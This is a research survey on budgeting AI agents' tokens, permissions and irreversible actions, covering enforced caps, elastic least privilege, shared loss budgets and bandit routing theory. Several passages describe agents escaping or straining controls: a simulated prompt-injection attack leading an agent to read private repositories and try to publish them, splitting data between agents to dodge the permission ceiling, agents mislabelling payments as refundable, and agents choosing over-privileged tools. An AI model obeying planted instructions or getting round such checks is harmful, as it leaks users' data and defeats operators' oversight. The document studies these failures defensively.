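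The agent's own estimate is more useful at the start of a run and on unfamiliar work. Before a run started, the program's error was only slightly smaller than the agent's (144,000 tokens against 152,000). Partway through a kind of task it had not been trained on, the program's error was 47% larger than the agents', but after training on 20 tasks of that kind, it was 15% smaller. A quick trial may also help before a long job, since *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task.

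In a replay of 288 recorded runs, stopping runs based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and the same share of runs finished. Ouyang and colleagues did not check whether the finished runs had solved their tasks.

### A visible budget, an enforced one, or both

Most of these studies change several things at once. Budget Tracker gives the agent advice and encouragement as well as budget figures, so its gains might not come from the figures. A fair test has to vary whether the agent sees its budget separately from whether the budget is enforced. It also needs a neutral message as a control, to measure the effect of adding any sentence at all.

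*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on small coding agents. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to repair 136 short programs, four times under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The neutral sentence told the agent that the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

| Cap enforced | Sentence added | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
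| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcement cut the success rate by 20 points and the tokens per solved task about twelvefold. Under an enforced cap, telling the agent about the cap helped by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, and a neutral sentence helped by 7.2 points, so the information about the budget added nothing. Telling the agent about the cap did 2.8 points worse than the neutral sentence (95% confidence interval for the difference −6.2 to +0.7). In a smaller trial, a running countdown did no better than a neutral line at every turn (58.0% against 58.7%).

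A stated budget also failed to act as a limit. When the agents knew the budget but nothing enforced it, 121 of 544 runs continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, 26 times the stated amount. Without a sentence stating the budget, 136 runs reached the ceiling, and they used nearly all the tokens spent in that condition.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a sentence in the prompt to control spending. They are weaker evidence about planning, because the model was small and an agent with two attempts at a short program has almost nothing to plan. The web-search agents could make up to 100 calls of each kind and choose between tools, so a budget display could influence more decisions. Nabi and colleagues add that an agent can count its remaining calls exactly but can't reliably estimate its tokens, so a visible limit on calls may be more useful than one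 on tokens.

Researchers still need to run the same comparison with current models on long tasks. The experiment would test each combination of hidden or visible and enforced or unenforced budgets, and include neutral messages. Another group of agents could receive a false figure, such as half the true budget. If they changed their plans to fit it, that would show that the number itself affects their behaviour. Several tasks should also share one budget, because most operators have to decide how to divide a budget among tasks.

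### Dividing the work

Managing its own budget can help an agent choose cheaper tools, try another approach or abandon a hopeless task before it reaches the cap, but this can't guarantee that spending stays within the budget. An operator can let the agent make those choices and use outside software to enforce the cap.

Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, tested such a division on agents that wait for events. For example, an agent might have to release an order once a supplier's website shows that an inspection has passed. Each check of the website costs money, and many pending instructions share one budget. A small learned policy proposes which checks to make now and which to save for later, and a separate program blocks any that would exceed the budget.

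To train the policy, Di and colleagues used hindsight to work out the best schedule of checks for recorded episodes. The policy then learned to imitate these schedules using only information available at the time. With 10 or 21 checks for a simulated week, it scored 1.9 to 2.6 points higher, out of 100, than the best fixed schedule, and it matched that schedule's results with 16% to 33% fewer checks. When the budget was large enough for most useful checks, a simpler policy that judged each check only by its immediate value preserved at least 99.9% of the quality achieved without a budget limit. Planning ahead was worth the extra effort only when a check now would prevent a more useful one later.

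## Whether permissions can be budgeted like money

An agent doesn't use up a permission by using it, so security engineers have limited permissions mainly by prohibition. Under the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, a user or program holds only the permissions its task requires, and the system refuses everything else. The alternative is to let an agent go beyond what its task normally requires and deduct the extra access from a limited budget.

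Pricing a permission above every agent's budget amounts to prohibiting it, so one system can use both budgets and prohibitions. The dispute is about which permissions agents should be able to buy.

### From risk tokens to priced roles

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed that intelligence agencies ration risk in tokens. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one token represented the risk of giving an average employee with Secret clearance electronic access to one document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. Employees might get new tokens once a year, and those who needed more would have to ask a manager.

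*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) explains why fixed rules work badly in places such as hospitals. The administrator who writes the rules can't foresee what access each employee will need. Employees know what they need but may misuse their access, and auditing every use costs too much. The paper cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals whose software let clinicians override a refusal. About 74% of staff could do this, and overrides made up 17% of all accesses to records, far too many to check.

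In ordinary role-based access control, each job comes with a fixed set of permissions. Salim and colleagues instead used those sets to decide prices, so that employees pay a base price for permissions that belong to their role and a higher price for others. Suppose a patient record costs one unit for staff on the patient's ward and five for everyone else. With a budget of 100 units, a doctor from another ward can open a record in an emergency without waiting for approval, but can't open more than 20. Ward staff pay too, so nobody can copy the whole database. Some earlier schemes charged only for exceptional access, which left employees free to misuse the permissions they already had.

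These schemes had two practical problems. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that researchers had concentrated on how to add budgets to access control rather than on how large to make them. The schemes also required busy people to weigh a price before each access. An agent can compare prices on every call without tiring, but it doesn't fear an audit and has no reason of its own to save, so software has to enforce its budget.

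### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues adapted these ideas to agents in October 2026 under the name elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions that don't use up its budget. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most permissions the agent may hold without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can ask for temporary grants from an issuer, a program outside the agent that hands out access credentials. A grant ends when its time runs out, the agent gives it back or the budget reaches zero. Grants last at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

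Some prohibitions apply regardless of price or budget. The most important one forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to send information out or change things outside. The repository attack in the first section needed all three. A session keeps each property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because what the agent read stays in its working context.

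While the agent holds extra permissions, it pays a cost per minute of

ρ = s · Σ h·w,

where the sum covers all the temporary grants it holds.

- The power w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other users' access.
- The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. With one property out of three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. A third would make s infinite, and the issuer refuses the request.
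- The factor h makes repeated requests more expensive. Each earlier request adds 0.25 to it, and this addition halves every 30 minutes.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with a short simulation of a coding agent. They chose the numbers to make its behaviour visible, so the results are not evidence about real agents. In one case, the agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. It first asks only to read the code, and requests write access once it has found the fault:

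| Minutes | Extra permissions | Properties in the session | Cost per minute | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40–46 | Read | Untrusted input | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Read and write | Untrusted input, outside changes | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The write permission also doubles the price of the read permission the agent already holds, because it brings the session closer to the forbidden combination. The agent gives both back at minute 52, having spent 93 units. Asking for both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units. The issuer shows the agent these prices in advance, and also shows it what it is paying for permissions it isn't using.

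### A bound on authority held over time

Let eₜ be the total power of the extra permissions that the agent holds at time t. The budget gains at most r units per minute from its refill. It loses at least eₜ per minute, because s and h are never below 1. The budget can't fall below zero, since the issuer withdraws every extra permission when it gets there. Over a period of length L, the agent can therefore use no more than it started with plus what came in:

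∫ eₜ dt ≤ b₀ + rL + Δ

Here b₀ is the starting budget, and Δ is the total of any top-ups, which are credits that the owner approves for particular requests.

In the simulation, the full budget is 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. In one hour without top-ups, an agent can therefore use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 power-minutes. That would cover 15 read permissions for the whole hour, or five write permissions if the agent renewed them. In practice the agent gets less, because once its session has two of the three dangerous properties, each unit of power uses at least 3 budget units per minute. At that rate, 900 units cover at most 300 power-minutes.

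The bound holds whatever the agent does, as long as all its access goes through the issuer. An access key in a readable file, like the one the agent found in the Codex session, would break this assumption. Delays in withdrawing a permission also add a little to the total. Parkinson and colleagues point out that any metered budget gives the same kind of guarantee, so the multipliers s and h don't strengthen it. They affect what the agent can do with its budget.

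### An attack within the budget

The simulation's other case is an attack. The user has 48 private repositories and contributes to a public one. At minute 90 the agent starts summarising reports on the public repository, one of which contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92 the agent asks to read one more private repository every minute, and its cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

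At minute 96 the agent asks to open a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read, on the public repository. The issuer refuses because the session already has untrusted input and sensitive data, so the ceiling forbids this. At minute 100 the agent can't add a ninth private repository because its remaining budget wouldn't cover ten minutes at the new rate, as the issuer requires. The issuer asks the owner for approval and adds the next 21 requests to the same message. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. It tries again to publish at minute 125, and the issuer refuses because the session still counts as exposed to sensitive data.

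The fixed prohibition prevented the leak. The budget only limited the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is long enough to copy them.

An attacker that held each permission only briefly could have read all 48 repositories. Suppose the agent asks for access to one repository at a time, copies it in ten seconds and gives the permission back. At the same prices, reading them all takes eight minutes and uses at most about 170 of the 600 units, even though the price rises with each request. The agent uses only eight power-minutes, less than 1% of what the bound allows in an hour. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits exposure rather than harm. They recommend that permissions whose misuse can't be undone go into the ceiling or require approval for each use.

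The ceiling also has a gap when several agents work together. An agent passes its session's properties to helpers it starts, but the properties don't follow data to an unrelated agent. One agent could write private data to a shared folder, and another could read the folder and publish its contents. Neither has all three properties on its own. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a check for such combinations. It links two agents if their combined permissions reach far enough across the organisation and either they can communicate directly or one can write to something the other can read. Each agent's effective authority then includes everything that the agents it can influence are permitted to do. The check can flag many harmless arrangements because it is based on what agents could do together, not on what they have done.

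### Varied tasks and routine approval

Prohibition alone works well when an agent always does the same job, but a general-purpose agent needs different permissions for different tasks. Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent that connects to GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a common type of access key. The key lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. The agent needs only two reading tools to summarise the reports on one repository. A narrower key would have stopped the attack, but the next task may be to repair the code, and the one after may involve another repository. The owner then has to either grant more access than most tasks need or approve each extension separately.

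Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These rates prove little by themselves, since most commands are harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

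The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to support making its automated check the default. The check does not reliably block dangerous actions either. In the March tests, it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. People may examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, which would be a reason to combine requests, as the issuer did in the simulated attack. Researchers have not yet tested whether owners reject malicious requests more often when requests are combined.

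Fixed permissions also can't separate good uses from bad ones. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, give the example of permission to read email, which an agent can use to summarise a meeting or to find password-reset links. They propose that the system weigh its trust in the agent's current information and plans against the damage the action could do. It would allow the action if trust is well above risk, ask the user if the margin is small, and refuse otherwise. They also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. This rules out certifying all agents beforehand, but a system can still refuse such an action when an agent attempts it.

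### Choosing among permitted tools

Even with suitable limits, an agent may choose a tool with greater privileges than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three standard tools and three with greater privileges, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in over 30% of scenarios before they had tried every standard one. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and under 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.

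Agents often chose powerful tools because standard ones had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An allow-or-deny rule that permits all six tools doesn't affect these choices, but putting a price on the powerful ones might.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models with a privilege cost from 1 to 10 in each tool's description. They compared these labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after failures, and with irrelevant labels that gave response times. The results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

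| Information given | Powerful tool before trying all standard ones | Powerful tool at any point | Completed without a powerful tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Costs and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The cost labels halved premature use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The agent tried each standard tool once and then chose a powerful one, although a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Three other models showed the same pattern. Combining the labels with the instruction raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool for seven of the eight models.

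This test put price labels on tools but gave the agent no budget. Using a tool marked 9 out of 10 took nothing away from the agent, so it had little reason to economise. The case for steering agents by price depends on a budget that runs out, and nobody has yet published the same comparison with one. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show another difficulty in judging restraint. It rarely used a powerful tool but completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra information, because it usually stopped and reported the errors.

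### Budgets for irreversible effects

Elastic least privilege charges for the time an agent holds a permission, while *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) charges for the agent's actions. Before each action takes effect, a program outside the agent estimates the loss that would remain after refunds, repairs and other remedies. If a budget shared by many agents can cover that loss, the program deducts it; otherwise, it refuses the action. A gateway reserves budget for a model call in the same way, but uses the call's price instead of expected damage.

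In one example, a company has 50 purchasing agents and can tolerate losses of $250,000 a day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000. A sudden price rise prompts many of them to buy at once. In a simulation, every order passed the limits on individual agents, but the combined loss averaged 2.4 times the company's tolerance. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the tolerance.

The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in all 300 runs. It charged each order 52% of its value, which the loss should exceed only one time in twenty. A $15,000 order therefore used $7,800, and the budget covered 32 such orders. The average loss was only 25% of an order's value, so a fully used budget led to losses of about half the tolerance. But the budget let the company carry out only 14% of the orders in the rush.

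The guarantee depends on correct charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When agents passed off final payments as refundable, losses did so in 77%. Losses can also rise together. If a price shock raises the average loss from 25% to 75% of an order's value, a budget that has approved $481,000 of orders faces a loss of about $361,000. In the simulation, this kind of shock pushed losses over the limit in 59% of runs. Such common causes are realistic, because in the recorded agent tests that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined, one planted instruction led 84% of agents on average to take the same outside action, although their tasks differed.

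Charging by a percentile can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a $10 million loss and otherwise does no harm. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so it would use none of the budget. Charging the expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst 5% of outcomes, would give $2 million, so a $250,000 budget would always block the action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention expected shortfall as an alternative but don't claim to have found the right measure. They also doubt that money, lost data and damage to reputation can always be measured in one unit.

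Budgets for the effects of an agent's actions suit losses that are moderate, measurable and possible to add up, such as those from purchases and refunds. Disclosing a customer database, if priced realistically, would exceed any reasonable budget, so the budget would in effect prohibit it.

### Where regret theory applies

The theory of online learning fits the metered part of these systems fairly well. A privilege budget that refills is the kind of replenishable resource that Chiefari and colleagues study, and an agent can assign a value to each unit as it does to a dollar. If a unit is worth 0.002 solved tasks, the careful build fix uses units worth 0.19 tasks, while asking for everything at the start uses units worth 0.48. The agent should choose the careful plan unless the broad one is much more likely to succeed.

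The regret bounds don't transfer unchanged. Most assume that an agent's earlier choices don't affect the current cost of an action. In elastic least privilege, the cost depends on what the agent already holds, what its session has seen and how often it has asked. The budget is also small. When full, it covers about six build fixes like the one in the example, and it refills enough for another every 19 minutes, so an agent would need days to learn a good price.

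The theory stops being useful when an agent learns by trial and error with irreversible actions. Its guarantees assume that the loss in any one round is limited, so that early mistakes become negligible as rounds accumulate. In the running example, if one leak does as much harm as 10,000 solved tasks do good, it outweighs everything the best policy achieves in a month.

Learning the risk by experience would also take too many trials. Suppose a tool leaks data once in every thousand uses on average. An agent would need about 3,000 uses without a leak to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, but the tool would leak three times on average over that many uses.

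Optimistic algorithms, such as the primal-dual method of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, make this worse because they favour unfamiliar tools, including dangerous ones. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system does the opposite. If it can't identify an effect, it charges the highest rate of any type the effect might be.

An operator can still use a learning algorithm after removing the forbidden actions from its list. The regret bounds then apply to the remaining actions, and the benchmark excludes the forbidden ones too. But someone has to classify the tools correctly first. If a tool that can send data outside is mislabeled, the agent can assemble the forbidden combination, and the mistake won't show up in its regret or its remaining budget.

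## Whether agents' costs match the assumptions of the theory

Even when an agent spends only money, the regret bounds hold only under certain conditions. Each round must cost little compared with the budget. The agent must learn the cost soon after it acts, see whether it succeeded, know how many rounds to expect and be able to skip a round without spending anything. Its choice in one round must not change what it can do in the next. A service that picks a model for each of many similar requests comes close to meeting these conditions, but an agent working on one long project does not.

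### Steps that are small compared with the budget

The bounds express the budget as a multiple of the largest possible cost of one action, because an agent must afford many trials before it can tell good actions from bad ones. An agent with $100 whose steps can cost up to $20 each may get only five rounds. At that price, trying two models twice each uses $80, and if their true success rates are 50% and 90%, the weaker one still does at least as well in the trial 35% of the time. A bound of order √T is of little use here, since √5 is 45% of five rounds, before any constants.

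The problem remains even if most steps are cheap. Suppose each step is a task, steps average $1, and the benchmark solves 70 of about 100 tasks. The $100 budget still counts as only five units, because one step could cost $20. With two models and a null action, the regret formula from the second section gives 69 tasks, almost as many as the benchmark solves. At the same average cost, the budget would have to be about $9,600 for the formula to give a tenth of the benchmark's total.

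With so few steps, the agent has to plan around the money it has left, and using a fixed price can lead to the wrong choice. Qin and colleagues give an example with two models and a budget of $7.50, if their cost units are dollars. The safe model costs $4 and solves 75% of tasks. The risky model always succeeds and costs $1 four times out of five, but otherwise it costs $9 and the service ends. The risky model has the higher success rate and the lower average cost ($2.60), so it scores better at every fixed price. Yet with three to six tasks left, the best first call is to the safe model. For three tasks, starting with the safe model solves 2.55 on average, against 2.44 for using the risky model throughout. The risky model is the better first call with one or two tasks left, because the agent has little to lose from an early end, and with seven or more, because the $3 saved would pay for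 several cheap calls.

How often very expensive steps occur depends partly on the length of answers. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) repeated prompts on two small open models. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured whole runs of a coding agent, with 15 repeats of each combination of task, instructions and reasoning effort.

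| What was repeated | How much it varied |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 chat prompts | 99th-percentile length averaged 10.8 times the median |
| Six example prompts for maths, coding and long answers | Longest response 2 to 4 times the median |
| Agent runs on five coding tasks | Typical spread in cost of a factor of 1.34 |

A run's cost is the sum of many calls, which may be why it varies less than the length of a single response. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, a factor of 1.34 means about two thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the typical amount. The most expensive of four runs would then usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found on 500 tasks. But the spread in dollars grows almost in proportion to the average cost, so large projects are also the hardest to budget for.

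A simple model explains the very long responses. If a response has a chance p of ending at each token, it runs past n tokens with a probability of about e^(−pn), which falls quickly. But p differs between responses. If values near zero occur with a density proportional to p^(α−1), averaging over them gives

P(length > n) ≈ constant / n^α.

If the probability of exceeding a given length follows a power law with exponent α, doubling the length divides that probability only by 2^α. If α is 1 or less, the average length would be infinite without a limit on tokens. Such a limit makes the largest cost finite, but it can still be far above the typical cost.

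Statisticians can replace the assumption of a small maximum with a weaker one. Wang and colleagues train a length predictor on the median of several responses to each prompt. Their error bound requires only that errors be symmetric and that the average of |error|^(1+ε) be finite for some ε between 0 and 1. If the training prompts cover the range of later ones well, the error shrinks as N^(−ε/(1+ε)), where N is the number of training prompts. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts when ε = 1 and eight times as many when ε = ½. The method improves the forecast, but a single expensive step can still use up the budget.

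### Costs known soon after the action

A price rule can react only to recorded costs, and long jobs and slow billing delay the record. Theorists call this delayed feedback and model it by having the agent choose D more actions before it sees a result. In an ordinary bandit problem with stable conditions, the agent loses no information by waiting, so delay adds at most about D rounds of regret for each action, however long the agent runs. In the adversarial setting, conditions can change before the results arrive, and the best possible regret with K actions and T rounds rises from order √(KT) to order √((K + D)T). With three actions, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100, these expressions increase from about 170 to about 1,000.

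Delayed charges also make the budget harder to enforce. In the running example, an agent that makes 100 strong calls before the first charge arrives overspends its allowance by $20. If jobs take a day and the agent starts 333 of them, it overspends by $67. An operator can limit the overspending by restricting how many jobs run at once.

### Doing nothing for free

An agent can always save without breaking its limit by taking the null action, but many services don't have one. The router of Qin and colleagues makes at least one call for every task while money remains, and may give up only after a failure. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) also requires an answer to every query. The cheapest model then replaces the null action, so there is less room to save.

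Waiting can cost money too. A rented server charges by the hour whether or not the agent uses it. The discount that providers give on repeated text also lapses, after five minutes at the rate Bai and colleagues used. At $5 per million tokens with a 90% discount, rereading a 200,000-token conversation on the next call costs 10 cents before the discount lapses and at least $1 afterwards.

The operator can subtract a fixed cost of waiting from the budget before applying the theory. If renting a server adds 5 cents to every task in the running example, the operator sets aside $500 and applies the theory to the other $2,500. The best mixture then solves 6,500 tasks instead of 7,000. This does not work if the agent can shorten the rental by finishing sooner, because the cost of waiting then depends on its earlier choices.

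### A known number of rounds

Most of the rules aim to spend B/T per round, so they need to know T, which businesses often can't forecast well. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, recorded the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains over five weeks. Weekly use at the 90th percentile was 5.3 times the median, and at the 10th percentile it was a twentieth of the median. However, the heaviest users stayed largely the same from week to week, so forecasting each engineer's use should work better than giving everyone an equal share.

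The agent doesn't need T if there is always more work to do. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for choosing among configurations of a language model. Its algorithm continues until the budget B runs out, each time picking the configuration with the highest plausible score per dollar. The score is the product of average results on several measures, such as accuracy and speed. If every trial costs at least a known minimum, regret grows only with log B.

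The assumption of endless work matters because, in the running example, this rule would settle on the cheap model and leave roughly $2,000 unspent. The constant is also very large. With these costs and success rates as the only measure, the theorem limits calls to the less efficient strong model to about 460,000, but the whole budget could buy only 30,000 calls of any kind.

### Success that the agent can observe

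An agent cannot estimate how many tasks it solves per dollar unless it finds out which tasks succeeded. Software tests can show this for some coding tasks, but much other work has no such check. Agarwal and colleagues compared token use with commits, the changes that engineers save to the company's code. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

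The company's logs did not show which calls contributed to which commit. In a separate survey, technical staff said in 89% of their evaluations of an agent that they had used it for something besides writing code. Commits would therefore be a poor measure of reward for a learning agent, because useful research and planning would be counted as waste.

An agent can still learn from occasional checks. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) considers a router that can have only m of its T answers graded, by people or by a stronger model. The router can choose any earlier answer for grading, and it picks the most informative one. With K models and d numbers describing each prompt, the regret bound is of order dT√(K/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. Grading 1,000 of 10,000 answers instead of all of them makes this bound about three times as large.

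With two models and eight numbers per prompt, lowering the bound on loss to 0.05 per task would take about 51,000 grades. At one cent each, the grades would cost $512, a sixth of the budget in the running example. Practical results can be much better than the bound. Wei and colleagues report that their routers learned to choose well from limited feedback on a public collection of graded answers.

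### Choosing models for a stream of requests

Model routing fits the theory best. A service may handle thousands of requests, each costing a tiny part of the budget. The charge is known when a call ends, and the answer to one customer rarely affects the next customer's request.

Qin and colleagues designed their November 2026 router for a budget that must stop the service on every run, not just hold on average. For each model, the router calculates

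optimistic chance of success − λ × (cautious cost / allowance for this task).

The router calls the model with the highest score. The price λ adjusts to spending after each call. After a failed call, the router tries again only if the best score reaches a threshold, which rises with each attempt and with overspending on the task.

To estimate the cautious cost, the router divides possible answer lengths into 2^K intervals. At each boundary it estimates the chance that the answer will be longer, then picks the shortest length that it is unlikely to exceed. With n past calls to a model, the estimate exceeds the true cautious cost by at most order

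2^(−K) + √(K/n).

Using more intervals locates the length more precisely, but the router must then estimate more probabilities from the same data. In tests, four intervals worked better than 16 or 32. The theorem also requires well-calibrated confidence margins. It bounds the error of the cost estimate, not regret, so it does not determine how many tasks the router will solve.

Qin and colleagues tested the router on maths problems (MATH500), science questions (GPQA) and coding problems (LiveCodeBench). The first four rows compare it with the best of four other learning routers, and the last row compares it with a commercial router in its cost-saving mode.

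| Test | Budget | Solved by the new router | Solved by the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500, 400 problems | $0.025 | 216 | 101 |
| MATH500, 400 problems | $0.60 | 387 | 384 |
| GPQA, 358 questions | $0.025 | 85 | 30 |
| GPQA, 358 questions | $1.00 | 269 | 269 |
| LiveCodeBench, 844 problems | $0.81 | 682 | 372 |

The new router helps most when the budget is small. On RouterBench, a collection of 36,497 queries with stored answers from eleven models, it led at ten of fourteen budgets. At larger budgets, the commercial router did better on coding, attempting all 844 problems for $1.62 and solving 732. The new router never solved more than 710. Failed calls explain part of this gap, but the new router solved only 704 problems at a budget of $5.71, when only one call failed.

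The budgets also exclude the cost of a warm-up on other problems from each test (100 problems for MATH500). Every learning router in the comparison received the same warm-up data, so leaving out this cost doesn't favour the new router over the others, but an operator would have to pay for the warm-up.

Qin and colleagues also built an artificial stream of 1,000 tasks for which they could calculate the best possible policy. The router solved 92% to 98% as many tasks as that policy, although it often chose different actions. Its performance was much closer to the optimum than would be expected from a worst-case bound for a stream of that length.

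The list of models also changes. During the JetBrains study, a new model appeared and accounted for 45% of all token use within two weeks. Li and Li's method, StageRoute, handles such arrivals at two speeds. At fixed update points it decides which models to keep available, up to a maximum of M. Between updates it solves a small linear program for each query to decide which of these models should answer. With K update stages and N new models, its regret is of order

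√(MKT) + NT/(MK).

The left-hand term is the loss from learning how good the available models are, and the right-hand term is the loss while good new models wait for their turn. With five new models, room for five, and 10,000 queries split into 20 stages of 500, the terms are 1,000 and 500, which together equal 15% of the number of queries. For a million queries and a suitable number of stages, the figure falls to about 3%. With the best number of stages, regret grows as T^(2/3), and Li and Li prove that no method can achieve a lower order. In simulations that included RouterBench data, StageRoute stayed close to a strong benchmark under tight budgets. It keeps to its budget only on average, so it would need a separate cap to prevent an overrun.

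### Projects whose steps depend on each other

In a long project, early choices affect later ones. Bai and colleagues divided runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into phases and found that about 30% of the steps went to exploring the code, 34% to repairing it and 17% to testing the result. Careful exploration may not solve anything by itself, but it may make the repair succeed. It also adds text that the model has to reread at every later step.

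Suppose an agent can attempt a repair that costs $4 and works 40% of the time. If it first spends $2 writing tests, the repair works 80% of the time. Writing tests doesn't fix anything immediately, so an agent that judges each step only by that step's result never writes them.

Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, face this problem when a service may call up to H models in turn for each query. They bound what they call myopic regret, which compares each choice with the best choice for the current prompt. With d numbers describing each prompt, the bound grows as √(KdTH), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the repair example, an agent that never writes tests has no myopic regret, yet it solves half as many projects as one that always writes them. Poon and colleagues chose this measure because predicting how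 an answer will change the next prompt may be as hard as the model's own task.

A constrained Markov decision process can represent lasting consequences. It describes a project as a set of states, such as "tests written, repair not started". In each state the agent picks an action. The action brings a reward, has a cost and determines the probability of each possible next state. *Markov* means that the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. The constraint limits the expected total cost.

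If the probabilities are known, the best policy again comes from a linear program. Let qₕ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. The program is

maximise Σ qₕ(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ qₕ(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ B.

Further equations ensure that the chance of being in each state matches the actions that lead there. With an average budget of $5 per project in the repair example, the best policy is to write tests and attempt the repair in five sixths of the projects and skip the rest. This completes 67% of all projects, while the short-sighted agent completes 40% and leaves $1 per project unspent. The price method still works, but the agent has to apply the price to the whole plan instead of judging each step separately.

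Learning the probabilities takes much more data. Suppose the agent works on N similar projects, each with H steps, S states, A actions and total earnings of at most 1. Standard optimistic algorithms keep both regret and the total overrun to order H·S·√(AN), with the overrun measured in units of a project's largest possible cost. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(HSAN) if the probabilities may differ from step to step.

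These bounds are large even for a small project with 20 states, ten steps and three actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it takes 60,000 projects for the lower bound to fall to a tenth of the maximum reward, and 12 million for the algorithms' bound to do so. For a single choice among three actions, it takes 300 tasks.

Complying with a limit more strictly takes still more data or computing. If the operator knows a policy that stays well within the limit, such as abandoning a project at once, an algorithm can, with high probability, keep the expected cost within the limit throughout learning. Regret still grows only as √N, but the constant increases as the margin between the known policy's expected cost and the limit shrinks. When the agent learns from a simulator, requiring the final policy to meet the limit exactly can multiply the number of trials by 1/m², where m is the margin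 as a share of the largest possible total cost, so a margin of one quarter can mean 16 times as many trials.

A limit on expected spending also allows some runs to overspend. To keep every run within $100, the designer can include the remaining money in the state. Counting in whole dollars multiplies the number of states by about 100. This mainly adds computation, because the agent can share what it learns between states. For example, a repair is no more likely to work with $60 left than with $50.

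For an unusual project that happens only once, N is 1, so regret bounds over repeated projects do not apply. The agent has to plan from what it learned in other work, from simulations or from the language model's general knowledge.

### The missing measurements

Researchers could test part of the theory with existing data. Bai and colleagues released the records of their roughly 16,000 agent runs. The records show how costs vary between steps and attempts, but the agents had no shared budget and the issues did not arrive as a real stream of work. RouterBench includes the result and cost of every model on every query, which makes it easy to compare routing rules, but each task takes only one call.

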